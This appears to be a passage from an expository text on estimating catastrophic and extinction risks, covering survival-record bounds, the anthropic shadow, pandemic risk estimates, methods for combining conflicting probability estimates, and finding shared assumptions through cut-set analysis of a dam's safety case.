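Ord and colleagues conclude that Giddings and Mangano's arguments are much stronger together than separately, because each covers some of the possibilities left open if the previous one fails. They still don't think the safety report should settle the question. If people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the whole case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound case would have to be below about 0.15%, and showing that it is would take a separate argument.

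The collider's safety arguments help in estimating the probability of disaster, because a disaster would require more than one of them to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the collider has a 10% chance of being able to make black holes, that these have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stable, that stable ones have a 1 in 100 chance of losing their charge, and that the remaining arguments then have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The combined probability is 1 in 100 million, or 65 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people. If two of those guesses are ten times too low, the expected deaths rise to 6,500. The calculation also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. The cosmic-ray argument offers some reassurance about those because it doesn't need to specify a mechanism, but it doesn't cover dangers that depend on the product moving slowly.

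The collider has run for years without any sign of trouble, but this adds only limited evidence of safety, because in some of the worrying theories a black hole made in its first week would still need tens of thousands of years to do any damage.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall use an argument that needs almost no facts about any hazard. Suppose that natural causes have the same chance, μ, of wiping out humanity every year. The chance of surviving for T years is then:

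P(survival) = (1 − μ)ᵀ

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. If μ were 1 in 87,000, it would be 10%. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors therefore say that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They also apply the formula to the whole genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives:

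| Record of survival | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of such a record | Annual risk that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

Each percentage is the chance of seeing this record if the risk were at a given level. It doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the risk is below 1 in 87,000, because that chance would also depend on which levels of risk seemed plausible beforehand.

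The bound for the genus is ten times tighter, but it concerns a different claim. Several human species, including the Neanderthals, died out during those two million years, and the genus lasted because others survived. Now that only one species is left, its shorter record seems the better guide to its risk of extinction.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors found their bounds consistent with how long other human species lasted and with the frequency of mammal extinctions, mass extinctions and the best-understood hazards. Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* gives a rate of roughly one extinction per species per million years from the fossil record, though estimates vary by a factor of four or more. That is an annual risk of about one in a million, well within the bound from our own species' record. It also comes from different fossils, so a mistake about when humans first appeared wouldn't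 affect it.

Both lines of evidence assume that the future resembles the past. This probably overstates the risk of human extinction from natural hazards, because billions of people on every continent are harder to wipe out than a few scattered bands of hunters. The 200,000-year record provides very little evidence about the risk of civilisation collapsing, since civilisation did not exist for most of that time.

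Steinhardt also describes what happened when the assumption failed for other mammals. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, some 34% of mammals died out, compared with about 4% expected at the background rate. After reviewing the evidence, Steinhardt attributes the excess mainly to humans and partly to a changing climate. A bound based on the mammoths' long survival would have been sound until people arrived. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors therefore offer no such bound for nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or anything else that our ancestors didn't face.

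### Whether survival is evidence

Observer selection could undermine this argument too. Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, so perhaps everyone who calculates such a bound has a long record of survival to base it on, however dangerous the world is.

To test this, Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors modelled how long a species might take to produce observers who can ask the question, and concluded that the bias was unlikely to change their bounds much. To see why in a simplified version, suppose that a species needs one lucky development, equally likely in any year, before it can study its own past. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, nearly all the species that succeeded would have done so early, because the slow ones would have died out first. Fewer than one in a million of the successful species would have taken 200,000 years or more. A long record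 of survival would therefore be surprising if the risk were that high, even among species that have observers.

The result depends on the number of developments needed. If three are needed in sequence, each very unlikely in any given year, about 7 in 100,000 of the successful species take that long. If ten are needed, about 10% do. If no species can produce observers in its first 200,000 years, every observer has a long record, so the record is no evidence. There is some reason to take such a fixed delay seriously, because farming began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, and the earlier climate may have prevented it everywhere. The comparison with other mammals is most useful here, because people can observe the extinction of other species.

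In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom raised a related worry. They argued that the geological record of asteroid impacts and eruptions understates how often the worst ones happen, because nobody survives to record the disasters that kill everyone. This gap is called the anthropic shadow. If half of 1,000 inhabited planets suffer a giant eruption, and only a tenth of the affected populations survive, then 500 populations have no eruption in their past and 50 have one. Only 9% of the surviving populations find an eruption in their record, although the true rate was 50%.

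Beard and colleagues note that most risk estimates ignore this effect, and that David Manheim thinks it makes the relation between past and present pandemic risk very uncertain. But the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that unobservable disasters don't distort what we can infer from the historical record.

Much of the dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Suppose eruptions kill everyone on 90% of the planets they strike, and the inhabitants of a planet with no past eruption want to know whether eruptions strike 50% of planets or 1%. If they count both their survival and the absence of an eruption as evidence, that evidence has a probability of 0.5 on the first hypothesis and 0.99 on the second. It favours the second by a factor of about two, just as it would if eruptions never killed anyone. If they take their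 survival as given, the probability of finding no eruption is 0.91 on the first hypothesis and 0.999 on the second, which favours the second by a factor of only 1.1.

Humanity's survival seems to count as evidence about extinction risk, despite the argument that it should be taken for granted because people could not have observed anything else. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. He could not have observed anything else either, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. If survival does count, the 200,000-year record is about as informative as it first appears, and the worry about a fixed delay mostly disappears.

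### Four estimates for engineered pandemics

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of human extinction from engineered diseases in several ways to find out whether preventing it was a good use of money.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" begins with the informal survey from the 2008 Oxford conference, in which the median participant put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 at 2%. The paper warns that such opinions are probably very unreliable.

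They next considered research on dangerous viruses, starting from Gryphon Scientific's range for accidents in the United States. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction, a figure they admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

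For terrorism and war they used power laws. Past attacks with chemical and biological weapons suggested that the share of attacks killing more than N people is about N⁻⁰·⁵, or about 14 in a million for 5 billion deaths. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that a disaster of that size would lead to extinction. For wars the exponent was −0.41. They assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would cause that many deaths, and the same 10% chance of extinction.

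| Source of the estimate | Annual risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Survey, spread evenly over the years to 2100 | about 200 in a million |
| Research on dangerous viruses | 0.016 to 0.8 in a million |
| Terrorism | 1.4 in a million |
| War | 0.5 in a million |

The highest figure is almost 14,000 times the lowest. But three of the estimates are within a factor of three of one another if we use the upper figure for research, and a reader might take this as a sign that the risk is about one in a million.

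Laboratory research, terrorism and war are separate routes to catastrophe, so their figures are estimates of different risks. Adding them, and allowing for some overlap between misuse and terrorism, gives a total of about 2 to 3 in a million. The survey is the only other estimate of that total, so there are only two arguments about the same claim, and the survey's figure is roughly a hundred times higher.

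The three lower estimates also share a weakness. Each depends on how often an enormous disaster would go on to kill everyone, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie had to guess this each time. If people are better at surviving a collapse than the two researchers assumed, all three estimates are too high. The estimates for terrorism and war also both rely on the power law. Changing the exponent for terrorism from −0.5 to −0.6 would divide the estimated risk by about nine, and the data come from attacks that killed a tiny fraction of 5 billion people.

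The record of human survival provides a rough check on this kind of extrapolation. Steinhardt finds that, among disasters since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, those with ten times the death rate are ten times as rare. A disaster that kills 10% should happen about once in 500 years, and extending the pattern to 100% would give an annual extinction risk of 1 in 5,000. At that rate, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about 4 in a billion billion. Either the pattern breaks down somewhere before extinction, or the last five centuries have been far more dangerous than the rest of humanity's past. The first seems much more likely for the wars, famines and epidemics in Steinhardt's data, but nobody knows whether the pattern would also break down for a disease designed to avoid the usual limits.

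The spread of estimates mostly shows how little is known about the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's practical conclusion is more robust, because they found that reducing the risk could be good value even on conservative estimates. With 8 billion people alive, the lowest estimate in the table works out to about 130 expected deaths a year, and the survey's to about 1.7 million, more than malaria causes. A government that counted only people alive today would treat those two problems very differently. Millett and Snyder-Beattie could reach a similar conclusion whichever estimate they used because they also made the moral assumption that the loss of future generations counts.

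## Combining arguments that give different answers

Millett and Snyder-Beattie produced two estimates of the same risk that differed by a factor of about a hundred, and reported both without combining them. Someone who has to act on such estimates usually wants a single number.

Suppose that three lines of argument put the chance of some catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their arithmetic mean is 3.7%. Another common method turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and takes the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

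(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.1111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0104

Odds of 0.0104 correspond to a probability of about 1%, so the choice of average changes the answer almost fourfold. Multiplying Bayes factors can give a third answer.

### Pooling and updating

Pooling combines several complete answers to a question into a compromise, whereas multiplying Bayes factors updates one starting probability on several pieces of evidence. If three assessors each report a risk of 10%, any average of their reports is 10%. But suppose that each of them started at 1% and reached 10% because of a different piece of evidence. Going from 1% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of 11. If the three pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, the combined factor is 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331, which raises the risk from 1% to about 93%.

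Either answer could be right. An answer of 10% is sensible if the assessors all read the same report, but it leaves out most of what they know if each found something the others had missed.

With 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the result of multiplying depends heavily on where the assessors began:

| Common starting probability | Result of multiplying the three Bayes factors |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
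| 10% | 0.009% |

If all three assessors started from a probability of 0.1%, one found no evidence either way and the other two found strong evidence of danger, but if they all started from 10%, two of them found strong evidence of safety. An assessor who publishes only a final probability therefore leaves out the starting probability, which other people need to combine that estimate with their own.

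Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied opinions that depend on one another because the experts share information. For example, two engineers might each read the records of 100 dams, find four failures and estimate a failure rate of 4%. Any average of their estimates is also 4%. But if 80 of the dams are in both sets of records, the engineers have covered only 120 dams between them. The combined rate is then 3.3% (4 in 120) if all the failures were among the shared dams, or 6.7% (8 in 120) if none were.

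### When to use which average

The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is correct when exactly one of the lines of argument is right and each is equally likely to be right. It then follows from the law of total probability. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments is a weighted version with two hypotheses, that the argument is sound and that it isn't. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who doesn't know which of two experts to trust, when one puts a probability at 1% and the other at 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.2%.

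The arithmetic and geometric means can differ enormously when one estimate is tiny. Suppose one line of argument gives 10% and another gives 0.1%, and a new calculation lowers the second figure to one in a billion. The arithmetic mean barely moves, from 5.05% to 5%, but the geometric mean falls from about 1% to 0.001%. If there is an even chance that the 10% line is right, a government would be foolish to treat the risk as a thousand times lower because of the new calculation. A figure of one in a billion also seldom allows for mistakes in the argument behind it, and an assessor should correct for this before averaging.

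The geometric mean is easier to defend when the estimates are all-things-considered judgements by people who have already allowed for being wrong. A very low estimate from such a person may reflect real knowledge, yet it barely affects the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. If everyone receives evidence with a Bayes factor of 5, the geometric mean of the three original estimates rises to 4.9% in either order. The arithmetic mean rises to 16% if they pool first and 14% if they update first.

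The discrepancy comes from keeping the weights equal, not from the arithmetic mean itself. If the three lines are rival hypotheses, evidence of danger should also shift weight towards the line under which that evidence was more likely. With that adjustment, updating before averaging also gives 16%.

Tests on questions with known answers slightly favour the geometric mean. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several rules on 69 geopolitical questions, using forecasts from about 1,300 people. The geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean, and moving the result further from 50%, a step called extremising, improved it again. The geometric mean was also more accurate on 847 questions from Metaculus, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy by more than switching means did.

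It's doubtful how far this applies to extinction. Extremising makes sense if each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so stays too close to 50%. Applied to the three estimates here, with a commonly suggested exponent of 2.5, it would turn odds of 0.0104 into 0.0104²·⁵, or about 1 in 90,000. Improvements in geopolitical forecasts from a similar adjustment don't justify dividing an extinction risk by more than 900.

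When to average can matter more than which type of average to use. Suppose one model puts the annual risk of extinction at 1 in 1,000 and an equally plausible one puts it at 1 in 100,000. Averaging the two risks first gives humanity a 0.6% chance of surviving the next 10,000 years. But the chance is almost zero under the first model and 90% under the second, so the correct figure is about 45%. It is safer to work out the answer to the actual question under each line of argument and then average the answers.

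### How many sources there really are

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n sources estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation c. The average of the n estimates then has an error with variance:

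σ² × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

The average of m independent sources would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

| Sources | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
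| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

However many sources there are, together they are worth at most 1/c independent sources, where c is the correlation between their errors. If the correlation is 0.5, we can treat each error as the sum of a part shared by all the sources and an equally large part unique to that source. Averaging many sources removes the unique parts but leaves the shared part, much as doubt about a shared assumption limits the Bayes factor. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) calls the result surprising and uses the work of the statistician Mahalanobis to explain it intuitively.

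Suppose the typical error in a risk estimate is a factor of ten in either direction. Averaging ten independent estimates on a logarithmic scale reduces the typical error to a factor of about 2.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, averaging reduces it only to about 5.5, and a thousand more estimates would reduce it only to about 5.1.

Clemen and Winkler concentrated on errors that jointly follow a normal distribution, because the mathematics is manageable and the approximation is often reasonable. The simple formula also assumes that errors average zero, that sources are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. Risk arguments may well violate all of these conditions. Assuming a normal distribution seems the most dangerous, because lines of argument whose everyday errors are nearly unrelated can still all be wrong by a factor of a million if they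 rely on the same false theory. The assessor also has to supply c, and unprecedented catastrophes have no record of errors from which to estimate it. An assessor might reasonably use the formula more as a warning against simply counting arguments than as a way to get a number.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Some people think it's a mistake to force every consideration into one calculation. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described an alternative in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each part and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, reaches a conclusion from each, and gives more weight to the conclusions from more robust perspectives. Robustness here means roughly the chance that a conclusion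 would still hold after more information and thought.

The main difference is how much influence a shaky argument can have. Karnofsky "sandboxes" such arguments, so their influence stays small no matter how dramatic their conclusions are. For him, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty deserves no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

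His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonise space. The sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccines twice, to allow for overstated evidence and organisational problems. She cuts the estimate for space research by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, for similar reasons and because experts and past experience favour the other charity. These cuts divide the space estimate by 8,000 and the vaccine estimate by 4, so space research still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher. It easily could be if the calculation includes all the people who might ever live on other planets. The cluster thinker uses the same facts but chooses vaccines, because several robust considerations favour them and only a fragile one favours space research.

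Karnofsky gives several reasons to expect better decisions from cluster thinking. One is that a single wrong probability can ruin a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson justified cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, with ten propositions that he thought were each 50% to 80% likely. If one of them actually had a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if he had left out a condition that unlikely, his estimate would be far too high. Another reason is that good forecasting systems combine models in ways that stop any one from dominating, and a programmer who saw one component of such a system differ from the others by a factor of ten billion would suspect a bug.

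He still uses sequence thinking to explore questions, and believes the world needs more of it, because it exposes assumptions to criticism and can reach conclusions that convention would rule out. But he prefers not to make the final choice that way. An argument with no visible flaw won't persuade a cluster thinker unless it also becomes less uncertain, perhaps because a quite different argument reaches the same conclusion.

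Cluster thinking is sensible for choosing between charities but harder to apply to extinction. Karnofsky claims that it produces better decisions, not more accurate beliefs, and a cluster thinker may end up with no probability to report. He also recommends "regression to normality", which means requiring an argument to be more robust the stranger its implications are. Any warning of an unprecedented catastrophe is strange, so expert opinion, past experience and conventional wisdom might all count against it. These three perspectives might do so because they share one context assumption, that the future will resemble the past.

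An assessor can also combine the two styles by weighing several kinds of evidence for each step of a chain.

### Many weak arguments

Sinick (2013) makes a related case in *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument*. As a mathematician, Jonah Sinick had tried to settle each important question with the single best argument he could construct, but his opinions kept swinging as new evidence came in. People with steadier and apparently better judgement seemed to rely on many weak arguments that pointed the same way.

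Sinick illustrates this with the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises a student's expected earnings. His six arguments include that graduates in such subjects earn more, that some very well-paid jobs require quantitative skills, and that conventional wisdom agrees. Each argument has an obvious reply. For example, those graduates might have earned more anyway. But if each reply has an independent 50% chance of defeating its argument, the chance that all six replies succeed is only 1.6%. Sinick knows that the replies overlap, so he settles for about 90% confidence in the claim.

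The calculation is a little too generous even if the replies are independent, because it treats the claim as established if even one argument survives. A weak argument can survive without establishing much. Bayes factors are a better guide. Six independent arguments with a Bayes factor of 1.5 each would raise a probability of 50% to 92%, but with a factor of 1.2 each they would raise it only to 75%.

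A shared flaw does more damage. If there is a 10% chance that one mistake defeats all six arguments, the chance that none survives rises from 1.6% to about 11%, and adding more arguments with the same flaw can't bring it below 10%. Sinick gave an example in reply to critics. An investor likes a start-up because its sector is growing, other investors are keen, talented people are joining and the product looks promising. A bubble could explain all four observations, because it could attract the money and talent and also bias the investor's opinion of the product.

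Other critics worry that a decisive argument will get lost among bad ones, which is a real danger with averaging. Suppose that the risk starts at 1% and one excellent argument, with a Bayes factor of 1,000, raises it to 91%, while four worthless arguments each leave it at 1%. The average of the five results is 19%, but multiplying the Bayes factors still gives 91%, because a worthless argument has a factor of 1 and changes nothing. Likewise, a decisive argument against a danger, such as a proof that a machine can't reach the necessary energy, stays just as conclusive however many vague reasons for alarm are added.

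A list of weak arguments can also obscure whether they are linked premises or separate routes to catastrophe. Good evidence against one of five arguments would look like a single point on the list either way, but it nearly defeats the whole case if the arguments are linked premises, and leaves four other routes if they are separate.

### Arguments collected to support a conclusion

The number of arguments on a list also depends on who was looking and what they hoped to find. Suppose that each consideration about a risk has a 60% chance of pointing to danger if the risk is high and a 40% chance if it is low, independently of the others. Three considerations chosen at random that all point to danger have a Bayes factor of about 3.4. Now suppose that an advocate goes through ten considerations and publishes three that point to danger. He could find at least three about 99% of the time if the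 risk is high and 83% of the time if it is low, so the Bayes factor is only about 1.2, even though his three arguments may be identical to the three chosen at random.

*Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis, 2016) describes a subtler form of the problem. Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver finds that the opera is best for that too. This would be a remarkable coincidence, because the best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, even when the two qualities tend to go together. For example, strong tennis players usually serve fast, but the fastest server in the world is rarely the champion. Oliver probably chose the opera first and then looked for reasons to support it.

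That gives Eleanor a reason to discount what he tells her, but he could still be right. As Gregory Lewis says, a biased person can have a sound argument, and convergence is less surprising if there are few options or if the two standards are very closely related. Lewis suggests watching for people who accept an important new consideration without changing any of their plans. He also suggests comparing people who met the same two considerations in a different order. If most of those who considered the opera first still favour it, while those who started from human welfare rarely do, something other than the arguments is affecting one of the groups.

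A researcher who has warned about one danger for twenty years and finds that each new theory makes it look worse is in much the same position as Oliver. So is an engineer whose every new analysis makes her own design look safer. A field also deserves some suspicion if its conclusion stays the same while its reasons keep changing, though its members may simply accept the same several reasons and disagree about which is strongest.

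### What a conflict can reveal

Philosophers have mostly discussed what to conclude when different methods agree. Jacob Stegenga objects that in practice they usually don't. He argues that different kinds of studies point in different directions, with different strengths, and that scientists have no systematic way to combine them. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) reports that he has called robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, and draws on clinical research to answer him.

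Stegenga also tried to show that no satisfactory rule for combining evidence exists, by analogy with Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replies that combining evidence differs from voting in important ways. This seems right, because a Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence favours a hypothesis, whereas a ranking gives only the order of a voter's preferences. Combining evidence is still difficult in practice, because somebody has to decide what the Bayes factors are.

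Trpin argues in *Against methodological gambling* that a scientist who doesn't know which method to trust does better, on average, by withholding judgement when the methods disagree. A government can't put off a decision about a possible catastrophe like this, since doing nothing is also a choice. But it can check whether the disagreement affects what it should do. A cheap precaution may be worth taking whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%, in which case the government can act without first settling on a figure.

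When lines of argument give different answers, an assessor should first check that they really conflict. They may concern different claims, such as extinction and the deaths of a tenth of humanity. They may also be imprecise. If two independent estimates each have a typical error of a factor of ten, they will differ by a factor of a hundred or more about 16% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, that would happen less than once in 100,000 times. A large disagreement is therefore some evidence that two lines are less dependent than they seemed, or that one of them is much less accurate than its author believes.

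If the conflict is genuine, at least one line of argument contains a mistake, and comparing the lines step by step can show where to look for it. Averaging their answers discards this information. In the influenza dispute, the two estimates were a factor of 40 million apart. Their arithmetic mean would be about half the higher estimate, and their geometric mean about 6,300 times lower than the higher estimate. A health official given only one of these averages would not learn that much of the gap depended on whether an infected worker would notice the exposure. An official who knew that could pay for better monitoring, or ask how often workers had failed to notice exposures in the past.

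An average can also be a figure that no evidence supports. The pattern of historical disasters gave an annual extinction risk of 1 in 5,000, and the fossil record gave about 1 in a million. Their geometric mean is roughly 1 in 70,000. An assessor would learn more by asking what stops a disaster from killing the last survivors than by averaging the two estimates.

Conflicts between two lines of argument are much less helpful for finding errors in assumptions that both lines share. Unreported accidents, for example, would make both influenza estimates too low without changing the gap between them. People trying to explain a disagreement also have little reason to examine the assumptions both lines share.

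## How to build arguments that do not fail together

Disagreements seldom expose shared assumptions, so an assessor has to search for those on purpose. Reactor engineers, military planners, intelligence analysts and people who check safety-critical software have all developed tools that help, and an assessor can combine them into one procedure:

1. Fix one claim, including the catastrophe, the period and the probability.
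2. Write out everything that each line has to assume, including its context assumptions.
3. Make a table of lines against assumptions.
4. Find the defeating sets, the smallest groups of assumptions whose joint failure leaves no line standing.
5. Look for a new line that would survive if the most worrying shared assumption were false.
6. Ask people who did not write the lines to attack them.
7. Report the doubt that remains.

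Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and the evidence about its parts is mixed.

### From a claim to a table

Suppose engineers want to reassure a town about its old earth dam. They claim that it has less than a 1% chance of failing from overflow in the next fifty years. Because the claim is only about overflow, it is clear that an argument about earthquakes doesn't support it.

Engineers might offer two lines of argument that a dam is safe from floods. The first is that water will almost never flow over the dam, because the spillway can carry any likely flood. The second is that an overflow would do little harm, because the dam's stone facing would resist it. Either line would support the claim without the other.

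The engineers could list what each line assumes by borrowing from assumption-based planning, which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. Dewar, Builder and colleagues explain in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) that military planners used to extend current trends into a single most likely future, but after the Cold War no single future seemed very likely. The new method starts with the assumptions behind an existing plan. Planners ask whether the plan would have to change significantly if an assumption were false, and whether any plausible event could make it false within the planning period.

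Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. Any significant plan has dozens or hundreds of assumptions, and most are as safe as the assumption that the sun will rise tomorrow. The dangerous ones are load-bearing, vulnerable and unstated. For example, someone planning a romantic dinner may worry about the weather and the traffic but never ask whether the guest likes seafood. Organisations can also forget assumptions they once stated, because these have become part of how everyone works.

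Intelligence analysts do something similar in a key assumptions check. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, a summary of the technique, analysts write their current judgement where everyone can see it, list every premise that must be true for it to hold, and challenge each one. The check is most useful at the start of a project, but Dewar and his colleagues found their own method more useful on mature plans, because the assumptions behind the hardest choices are less likely to show in a tentative plan. An assessor could reasonably check assumptions both at the start and once the assessment is mature.

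The engineers end up with this table:

| Assumption | Line 1: the spillway can cope | Line 2: the facing would resist |
|---|---|---|
| a. The rainfall records are accurate | Needed | |
| b. Debris won't block the spillway | Needed | |
| c. The facing is as strong as the samples of its stone | | Needed |
| d. The erosion formula works for so deep a flow | | Needed |
| s. The builders followed the drawings | Needed | Needed |

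Assumption d is a context assumption. It gets into the table only if somebody asks how deep the water was when engineers tested the formula.

### Finding the defeating sets

Suppose each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. Line 1 holds only if a, b and s are all true, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so it fails with probability 0.271. Line 2 has the same probability of failing. If the two lines failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.271 × 0.271, or about 0.073.

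But both lines fail whenever s is false. If s is true, each still fails with probability 0.19, because either of its other two assumptions may be false. The correct figure is therefore:

P(both fail) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.132

The defeating sets show where this risk comes from. They correspond to what reactor engineers call minimal cut sets. *Cut Sets* (2025) defines a cut set as a set of events, such as component failures, that together cause a system to fail. The failures of all the components in a plant form a cut set, but a minimal cut set includes only failures that are all necessary. In one cooling system with two pipelines, failures of the pump on one and the valve on the other form a minimal cut set.

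To find the defeating sets for the dam, an assessor picks one assumption from each line in every possible way, which gives nine combinations. Picking s from both lines gives s alone. The four combinations of s with another assumption are redundant, because s defeats both lines by itself. Five defeating sets remain: {s}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. Adding their chances gives 0.1 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.14, slightly more than 0.132 because the sum double-counts cases in which several sets fail at once.

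Multiplying 0.271 by itself counts s as two separate assumptions. ReliaSoft's *Minimal Cut Sets*, a guide to reliability software, describes the same error in fault trees, where people often treat one event that appears in several places as several independent events. *Cut Set Analysis* adds that such repetition can arise when a team works on one large tree. Two teams of engineers could easily hide a shared assumption this way. One might write that the builders followed the drawings, and the other might write that the dam is twelve metres thick at its base, a figure it took from the drawings.

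Cut sets can also expose mistakes in the tree. The *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, recommends looking for missing single points of failure and missing symmetry. In the dam example, a and b play the same part in line 1, so a list that included {a, c} but not {b, c} would be wrong.

Engineers also use measures of a component's importance, such as risk reduction worth, which is the current chance of system failure divided by the chance if that component could never fail. The equivalent is 3.7 for s and about 1.1 for each of the other four assumptions. The engineers would therefore gain much more by checking the dam against its drawings than by checking the rain gauge.

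All of these figures are chances that no line of argument stands, not chances that the claim is false. If the builders ignored the drawings, both lines fail, but the dam may still be strong enough. If the claim is false in 40% of the cases where no line stands, and never otherwise, it has about a 5% chance of being false (0.132 × 0.4). In practice, the 40% would depend on which assumptions had failed, because builders who ignored the drawings may well have left a weaker dam, whereas a faulty rain gauge doesn't weaken the dam. Lines based on testing also leave some statistical doubt.

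### Choosing a third line

The engineers look for a line of argument that doesn't need s. They could pour water down a section of the dam and see whether the facing holds. This test assumes that the artificial flow resembles a real overflow (e) and that the section resembles the rest of the dam (f). It doesn't depend on the drawings, because it uses the dam as built.

Alternatively, they could build a copy of the dam from the drawings and pour water down that, which assumes e and s. If e and f also have a 10% chance of being false, either test fails as an argument with probability 0.19, so the two are equally reliable separately. They are far from equally useful as a third line:

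| Lines | Defeating sets | Chance that no line stands |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | {a}, {b}, {s} | 0.271 |
| Lines 1 and 2 | {s}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} | 0.132 |
| Lines 1 and 2, and the test on the copy | {s}, {a, c, e}, {a, d, e}, {b, c, e}, {b, d, e} | 0.103 |
| Lines 1 and 2, and the test on the dam | {s, e}, {s, f}, {a, c, e}, {a, c, f}, {a, d, e}, {a, d, f}, {b, c, e}, {b, c, f}, {b, d, e}, {b, d, f} | 0.025 |

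With the test on the copy, every line still depends on s, so adding more lines of that kind can't bring the chance that they all fail below 0.1. With the test on the dam, there are twice as many defeating sets, but each requires at least two false assumptions.

A line of argument that avoids the shared assumption can be worth adding even if it is quite unreliable. Any third line that fails independently of the first two would help more than the test on the copy, as long as it fails less than about 78% of the time.

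The engineers could also drill into the dam to measure it, then replace s in line 2 with an assumption about the accuracy of the drilling. This would lower the chance that both lines fail, even if the new assumption were 35% likely to be false.

Choosing a line to avoid s is a form of forced diversity, which is possible here only because the engineers know the weakness. The new line also brings its own assumptions. Dewar imagines a company that responds to a rival by modernising its factories and, in its enthusiasm, fails to notice that the plan depends on stable interest rates. After adding a line, the engineers have to update the table and find the defeating sets again.

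The effort might be better spent on an existing line. Suppose that a careful survey of the dam would lower the chance that s is false from 10% to 1%. The chance that lines 1 and 2 both fail would then drop from 0.132 to 0.046. The test on the dam would bring it down to 0.025, but the survey might be much cheaper. An equally successful check of the rainfall records would lower the chance only to 0.119. Safety work can take a lot of effort. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a Paris railway whose safety-critical system had about 20,000 lines of code and took 100 person-years of safety work.

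### Common causes and missing rows

The figure of 0.025 relies on the premise that the seven assumptions fail independently, but they may not. If one careless contractor maintained the rain gauge and tested the stone samples, assumptions a and c could both be false for the same reason.

Reactor engineers have the same problem with components, since one cause can disable several of them. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry adopted probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1981 the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, published its own *Fault Tree Handbook*, based on a course it had run since 1975. The NRC handbook also covers computer programs for analysing these common-cause failures.

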